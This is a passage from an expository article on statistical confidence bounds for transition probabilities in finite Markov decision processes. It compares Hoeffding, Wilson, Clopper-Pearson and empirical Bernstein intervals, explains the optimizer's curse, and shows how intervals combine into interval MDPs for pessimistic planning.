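# Confidence bounds from transition counts and pessimistic planning in finite Markov decision processes

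## What do transition counts tell a planner, and why not plan with them directly?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with uncertain outcomes. At each step, a decision-maker takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. Inventory control, catalogue mailing and medical treatment planning can all be modelled this way. A planner who knows the probabilities can compute the best way to act, but they are usually unknown, so the planner has to rely on records of how often someone took each action in each state and what happened next.

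Transition counts come from a sample, and in a small sample the observed frequencies can be far from the true probabilities. Confidence bounds limit how far apart the two are, with a stated chance of error. Pessimistic planning looks for policies that still do well if the true probabilities lie at the unfavourable end of those bounds. The theory is most complete for MDPs with finitely many states and actions, where transitions can be counted.

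### States, actions and value

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes the most common form of a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s'|s,a) that the next state is s'. A state and an action available in it form a state-action pair. Each pair has its own probability distribution over successors, the states that can follow it.

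A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state on. If each reward is at most 1, the value is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Theorists call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, and it roughly measures how far ahead the planner looks.

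The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s'|s,a) · V(s') }

The sum runs over successors s'. The expression in braces is the action value, the worth of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. A planner can solve the equation by value iteration, which starts from any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

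### From counts to an estimated model

Let N(s,a,s') be the number of times action a in state s led to s', and let N(s,a) be the total number of times a was taken in s. The observed frequency N(s,a,s')/N(s,a) is the natural estimate of P(s'|s,a), and the MDP with these frequencies as its transition probabilities is the estimated model. Plain planning means solving the Bellman equation for the estimated model and using the resulting policy.

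The estimated model gives probability zero to any successor never observed after a given state-action pair, so the planner treats that successor as impossible. A pair that was never tried has no observed frequencies, so its transition probabilities have to be set by convention. In their algorithm for fixed data, Chi and colleagues give every state the same probability of coming next.

Suppose a planner must choose once between actions A and B. Each action leads to success (worth 1), partial success (worth 0.5), or failure (worth 0), and the process then ends, so discounting has no effect.

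| Action | Trials | Success | Partial success | Failure | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 120 | 40 | 40 | 0.7 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The frequencies for A are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so its estimated value is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. For B they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which gives 0.9, so plain planning picks B.

Those figures reflect two kinds of uncertainty. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains them with coins. Someone who knows every coin's bias knows which one to toss for heads, but may still get tails. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance and remains however much data is collected. Someone who doesn't know the biases can't tell which coin is best. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and shrinks as tosses accumulate. A's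 failures in the table are nearly all due to chance, while the uncertainty about whether B can fail, and how often, is epistemic.

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, distinguish internal variance, which comes from the randomness of outcomes, from parametric variance, which comes from errors in the estimated probabilities. They use a mail-order firm as their case. Each customer's purchases are erratic, but this randomness averages out over the firm's many customers. Errors in the estimated probabilities remain, because the firm applies the same estimates to everyone.

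### What a confidence interval promises

A confidence interval is the usual way to express uncertainty about an unknown probability. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition of a 95% interval as one produced by a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. This long-run frequency, called the coverage probability, is a property of the procedure.

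A procedure's confidence level is not the probability that a particular interval it produces contains the true value. Morey and colleagues show this with a deliberately silly procedure that takes two independent observations of a continuous quantity and reports the whole number line if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The reported interval contains the true mean exactly half the time, so this is a valid 50% procedure. But once the data are in, anyone can see whether the interval contains the mean, so it would be absurd to read the 50% as the probability that it does. That reading is no better justified for a sensible interval, though the mistake is harder to notice. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, reports such misreadings in every population investigated, including people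 with long experience.

The weaker guarantee is still useful for planning. It means that the method, run on many data sets, gives a false bound in at most 5% of them. To say that B's failure probability lies below some figure with probability 95%, given these five trials, a planner also needs a prior distribution. According to the guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, the 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the interval are correct. With transition counts, the main assumptions are that the trials of a pair are independent draws and that the distribution behind them did not change while the data were collected.

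The width of such intervals depends on the formula, but one example shows the scale. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, consider a possibly loaded die that has been thrown five times without showing one particular face. A standard inequality puts the probability of that face between 0 and 0.55, at a confidence level of 90%. The same interval applies to B's failure probability, so five trials without a failure are compatible with B failing half the time.

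### Where the counts come from

How unequal the counts are depends on how the data were collected, and Kueffner and colleagues distinguish three settings. With a generative model, the planner can sample any state-action pair at will, as with a computer simulator that accepts any starting point, so it can give every pair the same number of trials. In the simulation setting, the planner can choose actions but can reset the system only to its initial state, so pairs that are hard to reach from there get few samples unless the planner makes an effort to reach them. In the batch setting, the planner has only a fixed data set of past transitions.

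Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) write in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that data are usually fixed in practice, because experimenting on the real system is often unsafe, illegal or expensive. The counts then reflect the behaviour policy, the policy that gathered the data. A hospital's records contain many cases of the treatments its doctors preferred and few of the others. A behaviour policy that strongly favoured A would produce counts like two hundred trials of A and five of B. The best policy may well often visit pairs that the behaviour policy seldom visited, a mismatch that Yin and colleagues call distribution shift.

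### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Suppose that B's true probabilities are 0.5 for success, 0.2 for partial success and 0.3 for failure. Its true value is then 0.6, and A is the better choice if its observed frequencies are close to its true probabilities. B would still show no failures in five trials with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so its record would not be very surprising.

Suppose there are ten actions like B, each with the same true probabilities and each tried five times separately. The chance that at least one of them shows no failures in its trials is 1 − (1 − 0.168)^10, or about 84%. The chance that at least one has an estimated value above A's 0.7 is about 93%. Averaged over all possible data sets, the largest of the ten estimates is 0.88, although each action's true value is 0.6.

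Each estimate here is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples is the true 0.6, but picking the maximum introduces bias because it favours whichever action had the luckiest trials. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that a decision-maker who takes value estimates at face value should expect disappointment on average, even when the estimates are unbiased. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) recomputed some faulty simulation results and confirmed that the expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart. When one option is far ahead, it is chosen regardless of the noise, so picking the maximum adds little bias.

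Mannor and colleagues extended the point to MDPs, where an estimated value can be biased for another reason. Even for a policy fixed in advance, value depends nonlinearly on the transition probabilities because they are multiplied together over many steps, so unbiased frequencies do not give an unbiased value. The researchers measured both biases using the records of a clothing catalogue firm with 1.72 million customers. The 64 states combined how recently a customer had bought, how often they had bought and how much they had spent, and the decision in each period was whether to send a catalogue.

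For the firm's existing mailing policy, the bias was trivial. When the data were split into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each, the value estimates from the separate parts averaged $28.65 per customer, against $28.54 on the full data, with a standard deviation of $0.97. So when the policy is fixed, the spread of the estimates matters much more than their bias.

The results changed when they optimised the policy. They computed the best policy for a model estimated from 1% of the data, roughly 1.6 million observations, and then valued the same policy on data not used to choose it. The original estimate was too high by an average of about 6.3% of the true optimal value, which was $33.59. Estimation was much easier here than with B's five trials, because the problem had only two actions and thousands of observations for a typical state.

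Mannor and colleagues recommend valuing the policy on held-out data to correct the inflated figure. This works, but it doesn't improve the choice of policy. With a fifth of the data used for planning and the same discount factor of 0.98, the chosen policy still fell short of the best one by a little under 1%. They offer no general remedy for that loss, because the data lack the information needed to avoid it. Holding data back also requires having enough to split. Five trials of B, split between planning and checking, would be too few to be of much use for either.

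### How small errors grow over a long horizon

With a single choice, an error in the transition probabilities shifts only one average. Over many steps, the same error affects the value repeatedly. Meggendorfer and colleagues observe that the value can be off by more than a given tolerance even when every transition probability is accurate to within that tolerance.

The classical measure of this growth is the simulation lemma, which dates from work on exploration by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as follows. Take one policy and run it in two MDPs, the true one and the estimated one. Suppose the rewards differ by at most ε_R, and that in every state the two distributions over successors differ by at most ε_T, adding up the absolute differences over all successors. Then for every state

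|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ·ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

where V̂ is the value in the estimated model. The squared term is where long horizons do their damage. An error of ε_T in a distribution puts ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong successors. A wrong successor can cost as much as 1/(1 − γ), the largest value there is. The planner makes this mistake at every step, and summing the discounted steps brings in 1/(1 − γ) a second time.

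That reasoning counts too much. If a fresh slice of probability goes astray at each step, the total soon exceeds 1, and no process can go more than completely wrong. Lobel and Parr track how much the two distributions over states still have in common after t steps. At least a fraction (1 − ε_T/2)^t survives, and this gives a bound that nobody can improve:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

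Their proof that it is exact uses two states. The process never leaves the state it starts in, and one state gives a reward of 1 per step while the other gives 0. The estimated model incorrectly sets the reward in the rewarding state to 1 − ε_R and assigns a small probability, ε_T/2, to moving from that state to the other.

Suppose that slip is one percentage point, so ε_T is 0.02, and the rewards are correct. With γ at 0.9, the true value of the paying state is 10 and the estimated value is about 9.2, which is a tolerable error. With γ at 0.99, the true value is 100 and the estimated value is about 50, or half the true value. The classical formula allows an error of 99 in this second case, which is almost uninformative when the true value is 100. Real problems need not be this bad, since most errors do not lead into an absorbing trap, but the example shows that no bound based on ε_T alone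 can guarantee a smaller error.

The lemma compares one policy in two models, but the goal of planning is to limit the loss from following the wrong policy in the real one. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the value error. In the estimated model, the planned policy does at least as well as the policy that is best in the real model. Its shortfall in the real model is therefore at most the sum of the errors in the two policies' estimated values.

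Because ε_T has to hold in every state, one state-action pair with few samples can determine its value for the whole model. The absolute differences between B's observed frequencies and its assumed true probabilities sum to 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6. At γ = 0.9, the classical bound is then 27, even though no value exceeds 10.

### When plain planning works

Read alone, the lemma suggests that good planning requires accurate transition probabilities throughout. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved that it does not, provided every pair gets the same number of trials. They assume a generative model, draw N samples of each state-action pair and plan in the estimated model with no correction of any kind. Let K be the number of pairs and δ the error budget, the total probability with which the guarantee may fail. If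 γ is at least 1/2 and

N ≥ c·γ·log(c·K / ((1 − γ)δ)) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

for a certain constant c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the resulting policy is within ε of the best value in every state. The theorem covers any ε up to 1/√(1 − γ). It also tolerates an inexact planner, at a cost of 9/(1 − γ) times the planner's own error.

The formula does not depend on the number of successors, and it depends on the number of states only through the logarithm. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the main factor, 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), is 4,000, whether a pair has ten possible successors or a hundred thousand. With a hundred thousand successors, 4,000 samples leave most of the individual probabilities estimated as zero, but the plan is still good. This is because the Bellman equation uses a pair's distribution only to compute the mean value of the next state, and errors in the individual probabilities largely cancel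 in that mean.

The hard part of the proof is that the planner computes the values in the average from the same samples used to estimate the transition probabilities, so the errors in the two are not independent. Agarwal and colleagues address this with an auxiliary MDP in which the process can never leave one chosen state, so the values in that MDP do not depend on the samples drawn at that state.

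No other method could do much better. Chi and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that every algorithm needs at least the same total number of samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors. They also report a later result that extends the guarantee to the whole range of ε for a version of plain planning that adds a tiny random amount to each reward.

So the estimated model can be a reasonable basis for planning. Equal sampling gives every pair enough trials, so no action can look good merely because it has been tried only a few times. If B had also had 200 trials, its estimate would have a standard error of about 0.03 instead of the 0.19 that five trials give, and it would exceed A's true 0.7 in roughly one data set out of a hundred.

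Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain what goes wrong without equal sampling. They bound the loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimated value by the sum of two terms. The first is small if there is at least one good policy whose value is not greatly underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate among all policies. Underestimating a mediocre policy does no harm, because the planner would not choose it anyway, but a large overestimate of even one policy can lead the planner to choose badly. Plain planning on a fixed data set therefore has a strong guarantee only if the data are sufficient to estimate the value of every policy accurately.

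Buckman and colleagues accept that this worst-case bound will be loose in some environments, and the catalogue firm looks like one of them. But they argue that most real tasks are closer to the worst case. Poor policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data leave most of them uncertain, so some poor policy is likely to look best by luck. The argument is informal, but it fits the ten copies of B well.

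Their remedy, which they call the pessimism principle, is to score each policy by the worst value reasonably consistent with the data. A better-known rule for exploration, optimism in the face of uncertainty, does the opposite and scores each action by the best value consistent with the data. Which rule suits the decision about B depends on whether the planner can run more trials. A planner who can does well to try B. If B is as good as it looks, the planner gains, and if it is not, a few bad outcomes will soon lower the estimate and make it more accurate. A planner with a fixed data set can't correct the estimate this way before committing to a policy, and should take A unless B looks better even on an unfavourable reading of its five trials. Chi and colleagues build both rules from the same kind of expression for the uncertainty of a pair, adding it to the estimated action value for exploration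 and subtracting it when the data are fixed.

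## How wide should the interval around one transition probability be?

Each trial of an action in a given state either leads to a particular successor state or does not. If the trials are independent and each leads there with the same probability p, then the number k that do so in n trials has a binomial distribution. Let p̂ = k/n be the observed frequency. The planner needs a rule that computes an interval from k and n, with a coverage probability of at least a stated level for every p.

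Many popular rules fail the "whatever p is" requirement. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that these rules reach the stated level only on average over all values of p between 0 and 1. That average is not much use to a planner, because the rules tend to fall furthest short when p is close to 0 or 1, and a rare but disastrous successor has a p close to 0.

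Actions A and B have three successors each, so there are six transitions and six intervals. The chance that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, so a planner with a total error budget of 0.1 can split it equally among the six. Each interval may then fail with probability at most α = 0.1/6, or about 0.0167, so its coverage probability must be at least 98.3%.

### Hoeffding's interval

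The simplest rule with a guarantee comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Okamoto had proved the special case for coins in 1959, and some of the literature uses that name instead. Let X be 1 if a trial leads to the successor and 0 otherwise. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality applied to an exponential gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ c) ≤ e^(−λnc) · (E[e^(λ(X − p))])^n

Hoeffding showed that the expectation on the right is at most e^(λ²/8) for every p. The choice λ = 4c then makes the bound as small as possible, namely e^(−2nc²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so the total chance of an error of c or more is at most 2e^(−2nc²). Setting this equal to α and solving for c gives the interval

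[max(0, p̂ − c), min(1, p̂ + c)], where c = √(ln(2/α) / (2n))

(The preprint by Meggendorfer and colleagues prints the two endpoints the wrong way round.)

With α = 0.0167, the half-width c is 0.109 for the 200 trials of A and 0.692 for the five trials of B. The die with one unseen face had an upper limit of 0.55 after five throws because that calculation assigned the whole 10% error probability to a single face. Dividing it among six transitions widens the interval by about a quarter. Raising the confidence level widens the interval only slowly because α enters through a logarithm, but halving the width takes four times as many trials.

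Hoeffding's half-width does not depend on p̂. The bound e^(λ²/8) has to hold for a fair coin, whose outcomes vary the most, and the formula gives every other coin the same width. A successor that never appeared in 200 trials therefore gets an upper limit of 0.109, although a successor with that probability would have only about a one in ten billion chance of never appearing in 200 trials. The other rules are all designed to use the fact that frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less.

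### The normal approximation and where it breaks

Textbooks usually start with the Wald interval, which treats p̂ as normally distributed and estimates its standard error from the data:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2, which is 2.394 for α = 0.0167. For A's success probability, this gives a reasonable interval of 0.517 to 0.683. For B's failure probability, p̂ is 0, so the estimated standard error is also 0 and the interval is the single point 0. This would mean that B cannot fail, which five trials without a failure are not enough to establish.

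Suppose again that B really fails with probability 0.3. The interval misses 0.3 if there are zero, four or five failures, so its coverage probability is 80% instead of 98.3%. If the true probability were 0.01, five trials would show no failure 95% of the time, and the interval would miss each time. Budde and colleagues found a similar problem when estimating an expected reward in a small model where a rare outcome brings a large payoff. With 500 simulated runs, a nominal 95% normal interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time.

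Edwin Wilson proposed a better use of the same approximation in 1927. Instead of estimating the standard error from p̂, he asked which values of p are compatible with p̂ when each candidate p supplies its own standard error. The interval consists of every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, with the endpoints

(2np̂ + z² ± z√(z² + 4np̂(1 − p̂))) / (2(n + z²))

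When k is 0, the upper endpoint is z²/(n + z²), or 0.534 for B's failure probability, so the interval no longer collapses. But its coverage probability is still too low for some values of p. Suppose a successor's true probability is 0.026. In five trials it appears at least once about 12% of the time. Wilson's interval then starts at 0.027 or higher and excludes the true value, so its coverage probability at this p is 88%. This happens because the binomial distribution is skewed when p is small. One appearance lies 2.4 standard deviations above the expected number, and a normal variable is that far above its mean less than 1% of the time.

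A larger sample only moves the problem to values of p closer to 0, although the usual warning is about small n. With 200 trials, the same dip to about 88% occurs at p = 0.00065. The dip depends on the expected number of appearances, np, which is 0.13 in both cases.

### The continuity correction

A count can only be a whole number, while the normal curve is continuous. The usual repair is to let the curve start half a count earlier, which widens the set of acceptable p:

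|p̂ − p| − 1/(2n) ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for p gives the Wilson score interval with continuity correction:

lower = (2np̂ + z² − 1 − z√(z² − 2 − 1/n + 4p̂(n(1 − p̂) + 1))) / (2(n + z²))

upper = (2np̂ + z² + 1 + z√(z² + 2 − 1/n + 4p̂(n(1 − p̂) − 1))) / (2(n + z²))

The lower limit is 0 when k = 0, and the upper limit is 1 when k = n. For B's failure probability, the upper limit rises from 0.534 to 0.620.

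Papers have given conflicting answers about whether the correction is enough. A theorem in the preprint by Meggendorfer and colleagues states that the corrected interval keeps the stated coverage probability for every p, and Budde and colleagues said the same in an early version of their paper. They later corrected the paper and now list the interval as unsound. They cite slight shortfalls in coverage that Robert Newcombe tabulated in the 1990s, and they report that coverage falls short only at confidence levels of about 95% and above, with p near 0 or 1.

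If a successor appears once in five trials, the corrected interval starts at 0.0075. A successor with a true probability of 0.0074 appears at least once in 3.6% of data sets, and the interval misses the true value each time. Its coverage probability is therefore 96.4%, below the required 98.3%. With many trials, the coverage probability at the corresponding point, just below the interval's lower end after one appearance, is 93.4% for a 90% interval, which is enough, and 94.9% for a 95% interval, which is slightly too low.

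This is a particular problem for Markov decision processes, because splitting an error budget pushes each interval to a high confidence level. If 52 transitions share a budget of 0.1 equally, each interval may fail 0.19% of the time. At the weak spot the corrected interval fails 2.3% of the time, twelve times as often. This happens only when a true probability lies just below an endpoint, so a typical model may suffer little, but the corrected interval does not provide a worst-case guarantee.

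The mistake has practical consequences. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of statistical model checkers, which estimate probabilities in a system model by simulating it many times. Of the eight tools that do this with a fixed number of runs, three defaulted to a normal, Student's t or uncorrected Wilson interval. Their own tool, MODES, defaulted to the corrected Wilson interval for a time and then switched to the Clopper-Pearson interval.

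### Inverting the binomial test

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson avoided the normal approximation altogether in 1934. Their interval keeps every p under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or surprisingly low, using the binomial distribution itself to decide what counts as surprising. The lower limit is the p at which the chance of seeing k or more successes equals α/2, and the upper limit is the p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer equals α/2. Software finds both from the beta distribution:

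lower = B(α/2; k, n − k + 1), upper = B(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. Again the lower limit is 0 when k = 0 and the upper limit is 1 when k = n.

The guarantee follows almost directly from the definition. If the true probability is p, the upper limit lies below p only when the count is so low that the probability of a count that low or lower is under α/2. Together, those counts have probability below α/2. By the same argument, the lower limit lies above p with probability below α/2, so the interval misses p with probability below α for every p and n.

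Statisticians often call this the exact interval because it uses exact binomial probabilities, but its coverage probability is usually higher than the stated level. Suppose B's failure probability is 0.3. In five trials, the probabilities of 0 to 5 failures are then 0.168, 0.360, 0.309, 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002. The interval may miss the true value with probability at most 0.0167. No combination of counts has exactly that probability, so a sound rule can miss only when all five trials fail, which has probability 0.002. Missing after four failures as well would raise the probability to 0.031. The coverage probability is therefore 99.8%.

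A second source of slack comes from splitting α equally between the two directions. With five trials, the upper limit is at its lowest, 0.616, when there are no failures. If the true p is below 0.616, the upper limit is therefore never too low, and the half of α reserved for that error goes unused. If p is between 0.384 and 0.616, the interval cannot miss in either direction, so the coverage probability is 100%.

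This excess coverage shrinks as n grows, because each count then carries less probability. Budde and colleagues computed the exact coverage probability for 50 trials at a 90% level by going through all 51 possible counts for each p. Hoeffding's rule stayed above 98% throughout, far more than the 90% required. Clopper-Pearson never fell below 90%, but the Wald interval did for many values of p.

Some rules, including one by Blyth, Still and Casella and one by Wang, shorten the Clopper-Pearson interval while keeping its guarantee. Budde and colleagues describe them as intricate to program and say they require a great deal of computation. Meggendorfer and colleagues conclude from the literature that the gain is slight. They also proved that a more recent method, which other researchers had derived for Markov models in a very different way, is equivalent to a Clopper-Pearson interval with α/n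 in place of α. This substitution needlessly doubles the upper limit for a successor unseen in 200 trials, from 0.024 to 0.049.

### Successors that never appeared

When k is 0, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit has a simple form. The chance of n trials without an appearance is (1 − p)^n, and setting this equal to α/2 gives

upper = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

In the example, α/2 is 1/120, so the upper limit on the probability of an outcome that was never observed is 0.024 after 200 trials and 0.616 after five. An action tried 200 times without reaching some state might still reach it about once in 42 attempts, and B, tried five times without failing, might fail more than half the time.

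Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three: if an event never occurred in n trials, its probability is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has an adverse event, the adverse event rate is below 1 in 500 at the same confidence level. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p. Since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p and ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996, the solution is p ≈ 3.0/n.

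With the example's error budget, the 3 becomes ln(120), or 4.79. For 200 trials, 4.79/200 is 0.024, as before. For five trials, the shortcut gives 0.96 instead of 0.616 because the approximation only works when p is small. The plain rule of three is also too high after five trials, giving 0.6 when the exact 95% limit is 0.45. Above about 30 trials, it is good enough for most purposes.

Part of the increase from 3 to 4.79 comes from using a two-sided interval, which reserves half of α for the lower limit. A planner who decides to bound the failure probability only from above can use all of α for the upper limit, which lowers it to 0.020 for 200 trials and 0.559 for five. The planner has to decide this before seeing the data, because using the one-sided limit only when there are no failures and the two-sided interval otherwise can raise the total chance of error above α.

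### Using the observed variance

Hoeffding's inequality assumes the largest possible variance. Bennett's inequality uses the true variance σ² instead, and in the form that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give it, the mean exceeds the sample average by no more than

√(2σ² ln(1/α)/n) + ln(1/α)/(3n)

with probability at least 1 − α. For a coin, σ² is p(1 − p), so nobody who needs the interval knows it. Replacing σ² with its largest possible value, 1/4, defeats the purpose: the first term is then Hoeffding's one-sided bound, and the second makes the result wider.

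Maurer and Pontil replace the true variance with the sample variance V and pay for the risk that V is too small. They show that the true standard deviation exceeds the observed one by more than √(2 ln(1/α)/(n − 1)) with probability at most α. Giving half of α to this statement and half to Bennett's inequality, they obtain what is known as an empirical Bernstein bound:

p − p̂ ≤ √(2V ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

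For a 0/1 outcome, the sample variance V is p̂(1 − p̂) · n/(n − 1). The bound is one-sided, so a two-sided interval needs ln(4/α) in both terms.

The first term shrinks with the observed variance and disappears when all trials have the same outcome, leaving an error of order 1/n instead of 1/√n. The drawback is the second term, which dominates for small samples. With five trials it is 3.2 in the example, so the interval covers all of [0, 1]. Even with 200 trials, the half-width for A's success probability is 0.179, compared with 0.109 from Hoeffding's bound.

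Given enough data, the empirical Bernstein interval is narrower than Hoeffding's if p is below about 0.32 or above 0.68, but at p = 0.2 it takes about 3,300 trials to become narrower. Because it needs so many trials, Meggendorfer and colleagues advise against using it for single transitions. However, it can bound the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, including the value of the next state if scaled to that range, while the Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals need trials with only two outcomes.

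### The intervals compared

The table gives the intervals for the example at α = 0.0167. It also includes a successor that never appeared in 200 trials, though the counts for A have no such case.

| Count | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson, corrected | Empirical Bernstein | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of 200 | 0.491 to 0.709 | 0.513 to 0.683 | 0.513 to 0.681 | 0.421 to 0.779 | 0.517 to 0.683 |
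| 40 of 200 | 0.091 to 0.309 | 0.137 to 0.276 | 0.139 to 0.278 | 0.042 to 0.358 | 0.132 to 0.268 |
| 0 of 200 | 0 to 0.109 | 0 to 0.024 | 0 to 0.033 | 0 to 0.064 | 0 to 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.108 to 1 | 0.212 to 0.998 | 0.242 to 0.992 | 0 to 1 | 0.372 to 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 0 to 0.892 | 0.002 to 0.788 | 0.008 to 0.758 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.628 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 to 0.692 | 0 to 0.616 | 0 to 0.620 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0 |

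Meggendorfer and colleagues (preprint 2024, conference proceedings 2025) made the most systematic comparison for Markov decision processes. They asked how many trials each rule needs to guarantee an interval no wider than a chosen ε. The answer depends on p̂, which is unknown before sampling, so they looked for the worst case. They proved that the Hoeffding, Clopper-Pearson and corrected Wilson intervals are all widest at p̂ = 1/2 (with a mild condition on n for Wilson's). The required number of trials is therefore the smallest n for which the interval at p̂ = 1/2 is no wider than ε.

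A planner can fix the number of trials before sampling. Kueffner and colleagues show that checking the interval's width after every trial and stopping as soon as it is small enough would void the guarantee.

For small ε, Hoeffding's rule needs about 2 ln(2/α)/ε² trials and the corrected Wilson interval about z²/ε². Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the ratio of the two, 2 ln(2/α)/z², is always above 1 and falls towards 1 as α gets smaller. So the Wilson interval's advantage is largest for a single interval at a modest confidence level and shrinks when many transitions share the error budget.

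They then applied the calculation to nine whole models. Eight came, in several sizes each, from the benchmark collection of PRISM, a widely used tool for checking probabilistic models, and the ninth modeled a Mars rover. The baseline divided an error budget of 0.1 equally among all transitions and used Hoeffding's interval for each. For 100 values of ε between 0.0001 and 0.1, they computed how many trials the baseline needed with Hoeffding's interval and with a different one.

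Both alternatives reduced the number by a factor of 1.20 to 1.44, averaging 1.29 for the corrected Wilson interval and 1.28 for Clopper-Pearson. The factor was 1.44 for the smallest model, which has 52 transitions, and 1.20 for the largest, which has 299,024. The formula for the ratio gives the same two figures.

The formula gives 1.67 for the example's six transitions. Budde and colleagues report a larger saving for a single 95% interval with a half-width of 0.01, where Hoeffding's rule needs 18,445 trials and Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701.

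These figures are all for the worst case, a successor that appears in half the trials, and they understate what a planner gains at other frequencies. To match the Clopper-Pearson interval from 200 trials, Hoeffding's rule would need about 330 trials for A's success probability (p̂ = 0.6), about 490 for A's failure probability (p̂ = 0.2), and about 4,300 for a successor that never appeared. Many transition probabilities in real models are far from one half, since the probabilities of a pair's successors sum to 1 and at most one of them can be above 0.5. In one of the benchmarks, a model of a wireless network protocol, most transitions spread their probability evenly over 16 successors.

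Of the two better rules, Meggendorfer and colleagues found the corrected Wilson interval narrower when p̂ is near one half and Clopper-Pearson narrower when p̂ is near 0 or 1. The differences are small when the intervals are narrow. In the table, the widths for 120 of 200 differ by about 0.001, while for 0 of 200 Wilson's upper limit is more than a third higher. With only five trials, Wilson's interval is also narrower for counts of 1 and 4, but its lower limit of 0.008 for a count of 1 makes its coverage probability too low.

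Clopper-Pearson is therefore the better default for a planner who needs the guarantee. Its interval is at most slightly wider than the alternatives when the transition probability is near one half, it is narrowest for rare successors, and its coverage guarantee holds at every confidence level. Budde and colleagues also recommend it, and advise against using Hoeffding's rule to estimate probabilities. Hoeffding's formula is still convenient in proofs, where having a short expression that holds for all p matters more than a factor of 1.5 in the number of trials.

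The choice of rule matters little for B's current data. The upper limit on its failure probability is 0.692 by Hoeffding's rule and 0.616 by Clopper-Pearson. Both rules are sound, but neither figure helps much in deciding whether to prefer B to A. The choice matters more when trials can be added. If B continued without a failure, its upper limit would fall below 0.1 after a total of 46 trials by Clopper-Pearson and 240 by Hoeffding's rule.

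## How do intervals for single transitions become a region for the whole model?

A planner uses many transition probabilities at once, so all of their intervals need to contain the true values at the same time. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of the intervals' separate chances of failing, whether or not the failures are independent. If those chances add up to 0.1 for the six intervals for A and B, all six are correct with probability at least 0.9.

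Intervals for all the transitions of a model define an interval MDP, which contains every ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities all lie in the corresponding intervals. If each of the K intervals misses its true probability with a chance of at most δ/K, then by the union bound the interval MDP contains the true MDP with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

1. By the union bound, the chance that any interval misses is at most K · δ/K = δ.
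2. If no interval misses, every true probability lies in its interval, so the true MDP belongs to the interval MDP.

The true MDP therefore belongs to the interval MDP with probability at least 1 − δ. A set of models with this guarantee is called a confidence region.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe this as the standard way to learn such a model from counts. They set K to the number of combinations of state, action and next state, and use the interval from 0 to 1 for every transition of a state-action pair that has no trials. If the region contains the true MDP, each policy's worst-case value over the region is a lower bound on its true value. These bounds hold for all policies at once, so a planner can compare any number of policies and pick the one with the highest bound. That bound remains valid despite the optimizer's curse,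 which inflates the largest of many estimates.

### The price of being right everywhere

With K transitions, Hoeffding's half-width after n trials is

√(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

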